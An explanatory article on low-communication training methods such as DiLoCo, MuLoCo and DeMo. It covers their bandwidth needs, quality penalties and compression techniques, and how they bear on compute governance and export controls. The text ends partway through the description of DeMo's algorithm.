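# Low-communication training of AI models on scattered hardware

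## Why training a large model normally needs fast links

Low-communication methods train one AI model on computers that are far apart and exchange little data. Developers normally train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on thousands of specialised chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) in a single data centre, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds. The newer methods cut that traffic, in some cases by a factor of 500. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. These methods let a company run one training job across several distant data centres, and let strangers train a model together over the internet.

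Projects that train models over the internet are still small. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading commercial models. Governments have a reason to follow these projects anyway, because several ways of controlling AI depend on large training runs happening in a few big, conspicuous buildings.

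### What happens in a training step

A language model uses a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions are good. During training, the model processes text in batches of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, puts the usual batch size for recent models at 4 to 60 million tokens.

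Each training step uses one batch of text. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions, and the training program measures how far they are from the real text. In the backward pass, the program works back through the model and calculates, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. These numbers form the gradient. A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust each parameter a little to reduce the error.

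The gradient has one entry for every parameter, and at 32-bit precision each entry takes four bytes. A model with one billion parameters therefore has a gradient of 4 gigabytes, and one with 671 billion parameters has a gradient of about 2.7 terabytes.

One machine would take far too long to process trillions of tokens, so developers use data parallelism. They make several full copies of the model, called replicas, and give each a different share of the batch. With eight replicas and a batch of eight million tokens, each replica processes one million tokens and computes its own gradient. The replicas then average their eight gradients and all apply the result, so they have identical weights for the next step. Because the shares are equal, the average is the same gradient that a single machine would have computed from the whole batch, so splitting the work doesn't reduce the model's quality.

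Training normally needs fast links because the replicas average their gradients at every step. Each replica sends out a gradient as large as the model and receives the combined result. The gradient's size depends only on the number of parameters, so giving a replica less text to process does not shrink it. If the replicas skip the exchange, their weights drift apart and the averaged model gets worse, unless the training method accounts for the drift.

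A replica of a large model is too big for one chip. According to the playbook, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6,480 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, while an NVIDIA H100, a common training chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore also divide the work within each replica. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that these chips must exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so developers use the technique only over their fastest links.

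### Bandwidth and latency

How long an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second, here in megabits (Mbps) or gigabits (Gbps). Latency is the delay before a message of any size starts to arrive. The total time is roughly the latency plus the sending time, which is the message size divided by the bandwidth.

Distance sets a minimum latency. Light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a signal needs 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800-kilometre network that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses as an example. The same analysis assumes 100 milliseconds for the internet. A reasonable figure inside a data centre is 9 microseconds.

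The effect of that difference depends on how often the chips have to wait. Epoch AI's model of a tensor-parallel run with 120 layers implies 480 waits in every training step. At 9 microseconds each, they add up to about 4 milliseconds, but at 100 milliseconds each, they would take 48 seconds. Data parallelism needs only one large exchange per step, and the delay is very small compared with the time needed to transfer the data. Bandwidth is therefore a harder problem than latency for replicas in different places. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated low-communication training over slow internet lines and found no significant effect from latency.

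The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually full details of a large training run in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The run used 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, with eight in each server. Links inside a server carry 1,280 Gbps, and links between servers carry 400 Gbps. Epoch AI takes 60 Mbps as a typical home upload speed, which is more than 6,000 times slower than the links between DeepSeek's servers.

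Home connections vary widely around that figure. For the first half of 2026, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Highlights from Ookla's U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* gives a median upload speed of about 321 Mbps on AT&T Fiber, the fastest fixed network in the United States, and 18.1 Mbps on T-Mobile's home internet service, which runs over the mobile network. The table shows how long each kind of link would take to send one 32-bit gradient for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, in one direction and with no other traffic.

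| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send one gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a DeepSeek server | 1,280 Gbps | 17 seconds |
| Between DeepSeek servers | 400 Gbps | 54 seconds |
| Enterprise internet line | 10 Gbps | 36 minutes |
| AT&T Fiber, median upload | 321 Mbps | 19 hours |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbps | 4 days |
| T-Mobile home internet, median upload | 18.1 Mbps | 14 days |

A real cluster does better than the top rows suggest, because many links work at once and each carries only a slice of the gradient. Communication can still slow training inside a data centre. DeepSeek-V3 is made up partly of many small sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers found that passing tokens between the experts took about as long as the computing itself, so they had to write a new schedule that ran both at the same time.

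### The 5,000-year training run

Epoch AI used DeepSeek-V3 to work out what would happen if people tried ordinary data parallelism over home connections. The model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, for most of the run in batches of about 63 million. The calculation has three steps:

- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000.
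- Time per update: 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.
- Total: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

The factor of two is there because each replica sends its gradient and receives the average. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different experts. A batch of 63 million tokens uses practically every parameter, so the gradient has to cover all 671 billion.

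DeepSeek's own run took less than two months, or about 20 seconds per update, compared with 8 days in this example. More favorable assumptions would not come close to closing this gap of more than 30,000 times. AT&T's median upload speed would bring the total down to about 1,000 years, and 16-bit gradients would halve that. Home downloads are also usually faster than uploads, so the factor of two is a little too high. The example also generously assumes that every participant has a machine that can hold a full replica, which would take nearly 11 terabytes of memory at the playbook's 16 bytes per parameter.

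Epoch AI calculates that if an exchange over a 60 Mbps line must finish within ten minutes, the model can have at most about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

There are three ways to send less. Replicas can synchronise less often, taking many steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo. They can compress what they send by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest numbers. Developers can also split the model differently, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes on intermediate results (pipeline parallelism).

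*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) shows how much the frequency of synchronisation alone affects compute utilisation, the share of time spent on useful work. If a replica computes for 4 seconds per batch and then needs 60 seconds to synchronise over the internet, its utilisation is 6.25% (4 seconds out of every 64). If it synchronises once every 500 steps, it computes for about 33 minutes between exchanges, and utilisation rises above 97%. Utilisation measures only how busy the chips are. Only experiments can show how much the model learns from 500 steps without synchronising.

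### One owner or many

Two different groups want these methods, and writers often use the same words for both. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed training" only for a run that one organisation coordinates across several distant sites. A plainer name for this is multi-site training. They use "decentralised training" for runs on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both.

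The main reason to train a model across several sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power, but several smaller sites together might. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Companies of this size can also afford fast links between sites. In Epoch AI's example of 23 sites with a combined 10 gigawatts, dedicated fibre and switches cost about $410 million, which adds less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centres.

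A decentralised project has to use whatever connections its contributors have. The start-up Prime Intellect, for instance, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on chips on several continents. Organisers of such projects usually want to open up AI development and provide a counterweight to the largest companies. Decentralisation is a matter of degree. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that every project still had some central control, and that most relied on a central server or an organisation that assigned the work.

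A multi-site run still has an identifiable owner and large sites, but a regulator must decide whether five linked data centres count as one cluster or five. It is also unclear who would notice if a developer divided a run among several cloud companies, since each would see only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this tactic compute structuring and warn that decentralised projects could use it too. A fully decentralised run raises the more basic problem of who is responsible. There may be nobody to license or fine, and no operator a government could order to stop, because the network can continue after any one member leaves.

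Rahman's main scenario combines the single owner of a multi-site run with the slow links of a volunteer network. To keep the run hidden, a well-funded developer places its chips at many small sites, each below the size that the authorities monitor, and connects them over ordinary internet lines.

### Compute limits and export controls

Compute limits, which attach duties or prohibitions to computing power, depend on how visible training is. A model threshold is based on the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, wherever the training took place. The EU AI Act, for example, sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster threshold applies to the computing power at one connected site. A developer who spreads a run over many sites is still subject to a model threshold, though the run may be easier to hide. Spreading the run can also bring each site below a cluster threshold.

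US export controls restrict foreign sales of advanced AI chips, defined in category 3A090, to limit how much computing power other countries can assemble. The controls are most effective if a serious training run needs many of these chips close together. A buyer then has to obtain them in bulk and house them in a large building, and small shipments that evade the controls are of limited use.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) summarises the usual case for governing AI through computing power, which Sastry and colleagues set out in 2024: chips can be detected and counted, governments can deny access to them, and few companies make them. Rahman points out that frontier data centres are especially hard to conceal because power-grid monitoring and satellite images reveal them. Some proposals explicitly assume that large-scale training will stay in data centres.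 *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judged that training across large numbers of home computers was unlikely ever to be feasible, and concluded that governance could focus on data centres. But a year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned that the largest runs could become harder to detect within a decade if scattered training keeps growing.

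Low-communication training may be less of a threat to export controls than to compute limits. It lets developers use chips in more places, but a large model still needs at least as much computing as before. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect controls on chips to remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

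## DiLoCo and what it costs in model quality

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) reduces communication but can produce a worse model. In the most careful experiments, training with one or two replicas didn't reduce model quality, and training with eight reduced it by about 1% for a model with a few billion parameters. The reduction can be much larger with dozens of replicas, and nobody has measured it for the thousands that an open network might have.

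### Local SGD and federated averaging

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. In local SGD, each replica takes several such steps on its own data. The replicas then average their weights and continue from the average. Brendan McMahan and colleagues applied this scheme to phones in 2017 and called it federated averaging. It let phones train a shared model while each kept its data private. In 2021 Sashank Reddi and colleagues replaced the plain average with a second optimiser, which treats the replicas' average change in weights as if it were a gradient.

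Early tests on larger networks were discouraging. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues trained image-recognition models with local SGD and found that quality suffered with 16 or more replicas. Most researchers also synchronised at least every 20 steps, which is too often for slow connections.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) kept the two-optimiser design but let the replicas train independently for about 500 steps at a time. It used AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, to update each replica. It updated the shared model using SGD with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Streaming DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo, OpenDiLoCo and SparseLoCo are later variants of this method.

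### The algorithm

There are M replicas, each with its own share of the training text, and one set of shared weights, θ. Round t of training goes as follows:

1. Each replica m copies the shared weights: θₘ = θ(t−1).
2. The replica draws a batch from its own text, computes the gradient g and updates its copy with AdamW. It does this H times.
3. The replica computes its pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between where it started and where it ended: Δₘ = θ(t−1) − θₘ.
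4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. The outer optimiser updates its momentum, v(t) = μ·v(t−1) + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η·(Δ + μ·v(t)).
6. Every replica receives θ(t), and the next round begins.

Douillard and colleagues got the best results with an outer learning rate η of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9. The pseudo-gradient is the weights at the start of a round minus the weights at the end, because optimisers subtract gradients.

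In step 2, AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of the gradient, a ← β₁·a + (1−β₁)·g, and one of its square, s ← β₂·s + (1−β₂)·g². Apart from some small corrections, the update is w ← w − γ·(a/√s + λ·w). Dividing by √s makes weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones, and the λ term shrinks all weights slightly. Each replica keeps its own two averages from round to round and never sends them.

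Replicas communicate only in steps 4 and 6. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary data parallelism, but it happens only once every H steps. In the DeepSeek-V3 example over home connections, setting H to 500 would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470. At 8 days each, they would take about 10 years in total instead of 5,000. That is still far too slow, so projects that use home connections also have to make each exchange smaller.

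Here is one round with two replicas and a model that has only two weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared weights at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Replica A after H local steps | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Replica B after H local steps | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Pseudo-gradient of A | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Pseudo-gradient of B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, Δ | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Momentum, v (zero before this round) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
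| Outer step, 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v) | 0.399 | −0.133 |
| New shared weights | 0.601 | 1.133 |

Plain averaging would have given 0.7 and 1.1, so the outer step moves each weight a third further. Suppose the average pseudo-gradient in the next round is 0.1 for both weights. If no momentum carried over from the first round, both would fall by 0.133. With that momentum, weight 1 falls by 0.303 because the first round also lowered it, while weight 2 falls by only 0.076 because the first round raised it.

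A model with a single weight w shows how drift can raise error. Say the error on replica A's text is w², and the error on replica B's text is 3(w − 4)². Data parallelism reaches w = 3, where the total error is at its minimum of 12. If each replica trains alone until its own error reaches zero, A ends at 0 and B at 4. Their average is 2, where the total error is 16, and further rounds give the same average. Drift does much less harm in real training, because the replicas see similar text and stop long before reaching their own optimum. Still, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, note that the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function. The support for treating it as one comes from experiments.

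### The 2023 experiment

Douillard and colleagues tested models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a pick from 16 equally likely tokens.

In the main test, a 150-million-parameter model was trained conventionally for 24,000 steps, then for another 64,000 steps in several ways. The DiLoCo version used 8 replicas and 128 rounds of 500 steps.

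| Second phase of training | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with an 8× larger batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| One replica, 8× as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |
| DiLoCo with 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than data parallelism with the same computation and a five-hundredth of the communication. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that DiLoCo doesn't reduce model quality. But the slow run in the third row also used the same amount of computation, and it produced the best model. Making the batch eight times larger was evidently an inefficient use of the extra computing power, so data parallelism was a weak baseline. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that DiLoCo used computation and data less efficiently than the slow run.

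The researchers also tested DiLoCo under harder conditions. To make the data uneven, they clustered the text by content and gave each replica a different cluster. The final perplexity was 15.02, against 15.08 with randomly divided text. To imitate unreliable connections, they dropped each replica's update with a fixed probability, and a replica whose update was dropped continued from its own weights. With uneven data and half of the updates dropped, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised it by 2.9%. When they changed the number of replicas during a run, model quality depended on the total computation and hardly at all on when it was available.

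DiLoCo gained little from using more than eight replicas. Each replica took the same number of steps regardless of how many there were, so going from 8 to 64 replicas multiplied the computation by eight, but perplexity on uneven data improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. Douillard and colleagues listed these diminishing returns among the method's limitations, along with the small size of their models.

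### Scaling laws

Charles and colleagues, a Google team that included Douillard, ran a stricter comparison two years later. Each method trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, and DiLoCo's M replicas each received 1/M of every batch, so DiLoCo and data parallelism used the same computation. The team tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps.

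Charles and colleagues used these runs to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. They used the formulas to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which were too expensive to tune. The table gives the loss with data parallelism and how much DiLoCo's loss differs from it. They did not train eight replicas at the two largest sizes.

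| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
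| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Adding replicas to DiLoCo lowers model quality, but less so for larger models. DiLoCo with one replica produces a better model than data parallelism at every model size, and with two replicas it does so from 2.4 billion parameters up.

DiLoCo with one replica is ordinary training plus an outer momentum step every 30 steps. It saves no communication, but the outer step seems to help by itself. A developer with a single data centre can use that step too, so the fair comparison for two replicas is one replica with the outer step. In that comparison the advantage mostly disappears. Two replicas are slightly worse at 2.4 billion parameters and level at 10 billion.

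The differences at the largest sizes are also smaller than the uncertainty from choosing the learning rates and batch size, which Charles and colleagues extrapolated in two ways. At 10 billion parameters, the single-replica model reached a loss of 2.086 with one method, slightly better than data parallelism, and 2.103 with the other, 0.6% worse than data parallelism.

It is also uncertain whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. The fitted formula for the loss is L = 18.129·N^(−0.0953) for data parallelism and L = 19.762·N^(−0.0992) for DiLoCo with four replicas, where N is the number of parameters. The curves cross at about 4 billion parameters, and at 10 billion DiLoCo's loss should be about 0.4% lower. In the actual 10-billion-parameter run it was 0.3% higher, the same gap as at 2.4 billion. Better-tuned settings might have closed the gap, but the run gives no evidence that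 it shrinks beyond 2.4 billion parameters.

DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than data parallelism did, so a developer can use more chips at once and finish sooner. The best outer learning rate depended on the number of replicas and local steps but hardly on model size, so developers can find it on small models using little compute. Charles and colleagues also trained some models on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text, as companies often do, and the difference between DiLoCo and data parallelism stayed much the same. Longer intervals between synchronisations, up to 300 steps, raised the loss, but less for larger models.

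In simulations, training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size with data parallelism needed 324 Gbps of bandwidth to keep chips busy half of the time. DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7 Gbps. A company can easily rent a line that fast between data centres, but a home connection with an upload speed of 60 Mbps is nearly 30 times too slow.

### The penalty for many replicas

A company training across a few sites might need two to twenty replicas. A volunteer project might want thousands, and the penalty in model quality could then determine whether the project is worthwhile.

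Using results from Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI roughly estimated that going from one replica to eight reduces model quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the penalty follows a power law, the compute needed for equal quality grows as Mˣ, where M is the number of replicas. Since 8ˣ = 1.5, x = ln 1.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.195. For 10,000 replicas, the factor is 10,000^0.195 ≈ 6, though Epoch AI described this extrapolation as naive.

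The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs together gives a similar but higher answer. It is L = 19.226·N^(−0.0985)·M^(0.0116), where N is the model's size and M is the number of replicas, so training with eight replicas gives a loss 2.4% higher than training with one. To make up for that, the model has to be 1.28 times as large. Since a larger model is also trained on proportionally more text, compute grows with the square of its size, in this case by a factor of 1.6. The same calculation for 10,000 replicas gives a factor of nearly 9.

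Results from up to eight replicas are weak support for either figure, since ten thousand is 1,250 times as many. The doublings from one to eight are not enough to determine what kind of curve the penalty follows. When Charles and colleagues tested four formulas on models they had left out of the fit, a simple power law did worst.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained models of 178 and 512 million parameters with up to 96 replicas, again with a fixed amount of text and 30 local steps. With AdamW and eight replicas, their larger model was 1.7% worse than with data parallelism, the same gap that Charles and colleagues had found at 550 million parameters on different text. With 96 replicas, it was 12% worse, while the power law predicts about 5%.

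The gap looks even bigger in terms of compute. By the scaling law for data parallelism, a 12% higher loss corresponds to roughly a factor of 10 in compute, while Epoch AI's curve gives only 2.4 for 96 replicas. This conversion is crude because it applies a formula from one set of models to another. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DiLoCo, because Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch at 2 million tokens regardless of the number of replicas, although Charles and colleagues had found that more replicas work best with a larger total batch. The models were also small, and with 64 replicas the penalty was 11% for the 178-million-parameter model and 9% for the larger one. Still, for AdamW on models of this size, a factor of 6 at 10,000 replicas looks far too low.

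The batch size also limits the number of replicas. The batch of 2 million tokens contained about 1,000 passages of 2,048 tokens each, too few to give 10,000 replicas one passage each. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens would give each replica about 6,300 tokens. Only very large training runs could use so many replicas in this way, and nobody has measured the penalty in such runs.

### Changing the optimiser

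Most of the penalty had little to do with replicas drifting apart during long stretches of local training. Belilovsky and colleagues tested this by averaging the replicas of the 178-million-parameter model after every step. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss was still 9.6% higher than with data parallelism, compared with 11% higher at 30 local steps.

The cause is that AdamW divides a gradient by its typical size, which keeps the direction of a fresh gradient but loses much of its magnitude. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of +3 and −1 for the same weight. Data parallelism averages them to +1 before applying AdamW, so the weight still moves. In DiLoCo, each replica applies AdamW before the averaging. In the extreme case, the two replicas move the weight by one unit in opposite directions, and the average is zero. With more replicas, each one processes a smaller share of the batch,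 so its gradient is noisier and such cancellations are more common.

A different inner optimiser should therefore help. *MuLoCo* (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that works on whole matrices of weights. An update to a matrix combines separate directions, each with its own strength. Muon gives them all the same strength, so a few directions can't dominate the update. The pseudo-gradients from Muon replicas pointed in the right direction more consistently than those from AdamW replicas.

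Thérien and colleagues tuned both DiLoCo and MuLoCo at five sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, with up to 16 replicas. MuLoCo beat DiLoCo at every size. With more than two replicas, it also lost less quality relative to data-parallel training with the same optimiser. In 2026 they added models with 15 billion parameters, the largest in any of these comparisons. At that size, MuLoCo with 16 replicas nearly matched MuLoCo with one, and it equalled data-parallel AdamW on standard benchmarks. However, AdamW is a weaker baseline than Muon, which also improves ordinary data-parallel training. In slides about their method, Thérien and colleagues still call the loss of quality with more replicas "DiLoCo's biggest problem".

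Muon does less well with more replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues compared it with two optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, that use statistics from past gradients to spread the noise in each update evenly over all directions. These were the losses for the 512-million-parameter model:

| Inner optimiser | Data parallelism | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 64 replicas | 96 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
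| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.881 | 2.958 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.738 | 2.787 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.649 | 2.676 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.646 | 2.663 |

With 96 replicas, SPlus was only 2.1% worse than its own data-parallel result, compared with 4.4% for SOAP and 7.7% for Muon. The 2.1% figure slightly overstates how well SPlus did, because its data-parallel result was mediocre. A developer with a good data centre would pick SOAP, and the best 96-replica model was 3.9% worse than data-parallel SOAP. It was just 0.6% worse than data-parallel AdamW, the usual standard in this field. SOAP and SPlus also need more memory than Muon, which matters little in a data centre but a lot on a contributor's single machine.

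Developers can also keep AdamW and change how the replicas combine their work. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, noticed that averaging pseudo-gradients closely resembles model merging, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one. Their method, IsoLoCo, borrows a merging technique that breaks each matrix of the averaged pseudo-gradient into its separate directions and sets the strength of each to their average. IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo with up to 128 replicas, and its lead grew with the number of replicas. Belilovsky and colleagues later improved it by lengthening AdamW's memory of past gradients as the replicas' batches got smaller. With 64 replicas and 512 million parameters, the improved version reached a loss of 2.702, about 2% higher than the loss with data-parallel AdamW.

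So the penalty depends heavily on the optimiser, and neither Epoch AI's factor of 6 nor the factor of 10 for AdamW is a fixed property of low-communication training. But the evidence for the improvements is narrow. The studies of Muon, SPlus and IsoLoCo share several authors, most of them at the Montreal institute Mila. Belilovsky and colleagues used as many as 96 replicas only on models with about half a billion parameters, and Thérien and colleagues trained their 15-billion-parameter models with at most 16 replicas.

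### Results after fine-tuning

Most of these studies judge a model by its loss on ordinary text, but users care about what it can do after fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, followed a model through the whole training process and reported a collapse.

They used nanochat, a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage of building a chatbot. The model had about 550 million parameters. Eight replicas synchronised every 100 steps during the main training and every 30 steps during two further stages, one on dialogues and practice questions and one of supervised fine-tuning. A second model used data parallelism throughout. A third used DiLoCo for the main training and data parallelism afterwards. Their scores at the end were:

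| Benchmark | Data parallelism | DiLoCo | DiLoCo, then data parallelism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

ARC-Easy and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, mostly with four options, so the DiLoCo models did no better than guessing. Switching to data parallelism for the later stages did not help. Acker and colleagues concluded that the replicas' internal representations had drifted apart during the main training, and that averaging them caused damage that later training could not repair.

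In Acker and colleagues' main training run, though, the DiLoCo model's loss was already 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model's. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 for eight replicas at this model size. Acker and colleagues regarded their results as consistent with that study, but a gap three to four times as large suggests a problem with the set-up. They used a longer interval of 100 steps, which may explain part of the gap. They also based their settings on those of Charles and colleagues, who used AdamW alone, whereas nanochat trains with a mixture of AdamW and Muon.

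A model with a much higher loss could fail these tests even if DiLoCo did no special damage. The data-parallel model did only modestly better than guessing on MMLU, and a slightly weaker model might never have learned to answer multiple-choice questions. All three models scored so low in mathematics and programming that those results are weak evidence for or against such damage.

Other results are more favorable to DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues tested their models on three sets of common-sense and science questions, and found that DiLoCo with one replica did better than data parallelism in nearly every setting. The 15-billion-parameter MuLoCo model with 16 replicas was also competitive on benchmarks. But these models were tested before fine-tuning, so the results do not settle what happens after it. To tell whether the collapse after fine-tuning came from DiLoCo itself or from its higher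 loss, researchers would need to stop a data-parallel model early, at the same loss as the DiLoCo model, and fine-tune it in the same way. Acker and colleagues did not include such a model.

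## DeMo and the compression of gradients

DiLoCo's replicas exchange full-size updates, but rarely. The alternative is to exchange at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism, but make each message much smaller. The best-known such method, DeMo (Decoupled Momentum), cut the data that each replica sends by a factor of nearly 90 in tests on small models, with little apparent loss of quality. The company Nous Research then used it to train Consilience-40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, over the internet. Consilience did badly on standard tests, and the published evidence doesn't show whether compression was the reason.

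### Fewer bits, fewer numbers

Quantisation means sending each number with fewer bits. Suppose a replica sends four gradient entries: 0.83, −0.42, 0.07 and −0.91. At 32 bits each, they take 128 bits. If the sender and receiver agree on four levels, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, two bits are enough to pick a level, and the message shrinks to 8 bits. The receiver gets 0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.9. The large entries are nearly right, but 0.07 has become more than four times as big.

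Quantisation must leave at least one bit per number, so it can shrink a 32-bit gradient by a factor of 32 at most. Google's Streaming DiLoCo uses 4 bits. Epoch AI noted at the end of 2025 that nobody had yet shown 1-bit gradients to work at scale.

Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest in magnitude. If the entries are 0.1, −2.0, 0.3, 0.0, 1.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, a replica that sends the top two transmits −2.0 and 1.5 along with their positions, 2 and 5, and the receiver treats the other six as zero. The saving has no fixed limit, but the positions also take up space. Identifying one entry among 4,096 takes 12 bits, which can be more than the number itself needs after quantisation.

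Both techniques introduce errors. Random errors mostly cancel out over many steps, but errors that always point the same way bias the training. Suppose a replica can send only one of two gradient entries at each step. The gradient of weight A alternates between +1.0 and −1.0, while the gradient of weight B is always 0.3. The replica always sends A's gradient because it is larger in magnitude. After ten steps, A is back where it started and B has not moved, although B's gradients add up to 3.0. Training for longer doesn't help, because the replica never sends B's gradient.

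Quantisation can push a weight the wrong way. If a weight's gradients over four steps are +4, −1, −1 and −1, they add up to +1. A replica that sends only the signs transmits +1, −1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple problem that training with signs alone can't solve, even with exact gradients and the best possible step size.

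Their remedy was error feedback. Each replica stores whatever compression left out and adds it to the next update before compressing again. Here is what happens to weights A and B:

| Step | New gradient of A | New gradient of B | A with remainder | B with remainder | Sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.0 | 0.3 | +1.0 | 0.3 | A: +1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.6 | A: −1.0 |
| 3 | +1.0 | 0.3 | +1.0 | 0.9 | A: +1.0 |
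| 4 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.2 | B: 1.2 |
| 5 | +1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | B: 0.3 |

After five steps the replica has sent 1.5 for B and +1.0 for A, exactly the sums of their gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with error feedback, training converges under sign compression and other compression schemes. Error feedback delays some information by a few steps and requires each replica to store one extra number per weight.

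### How DeMo works

Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, avoided the extra storage by using the optimiser's momentum, its running total of past gradients, to hold the remainder. Each replica has its own momentum m, which it never sends in full. One training step goes as follows:

1. Each replica computes a gradient g from its own share of the batch. The replicas do not average these gradients.
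2. The replica adds the gradient to its momentum: m ← β·m + g, with β = 0.999.
3. It divides m into chunks, usually blocks of 64 × 64 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each. The DCT rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a sum of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, each with its own strength.
4. It selects the k strongest patterns in each chunk and converts them back into ordinary numbers, q.
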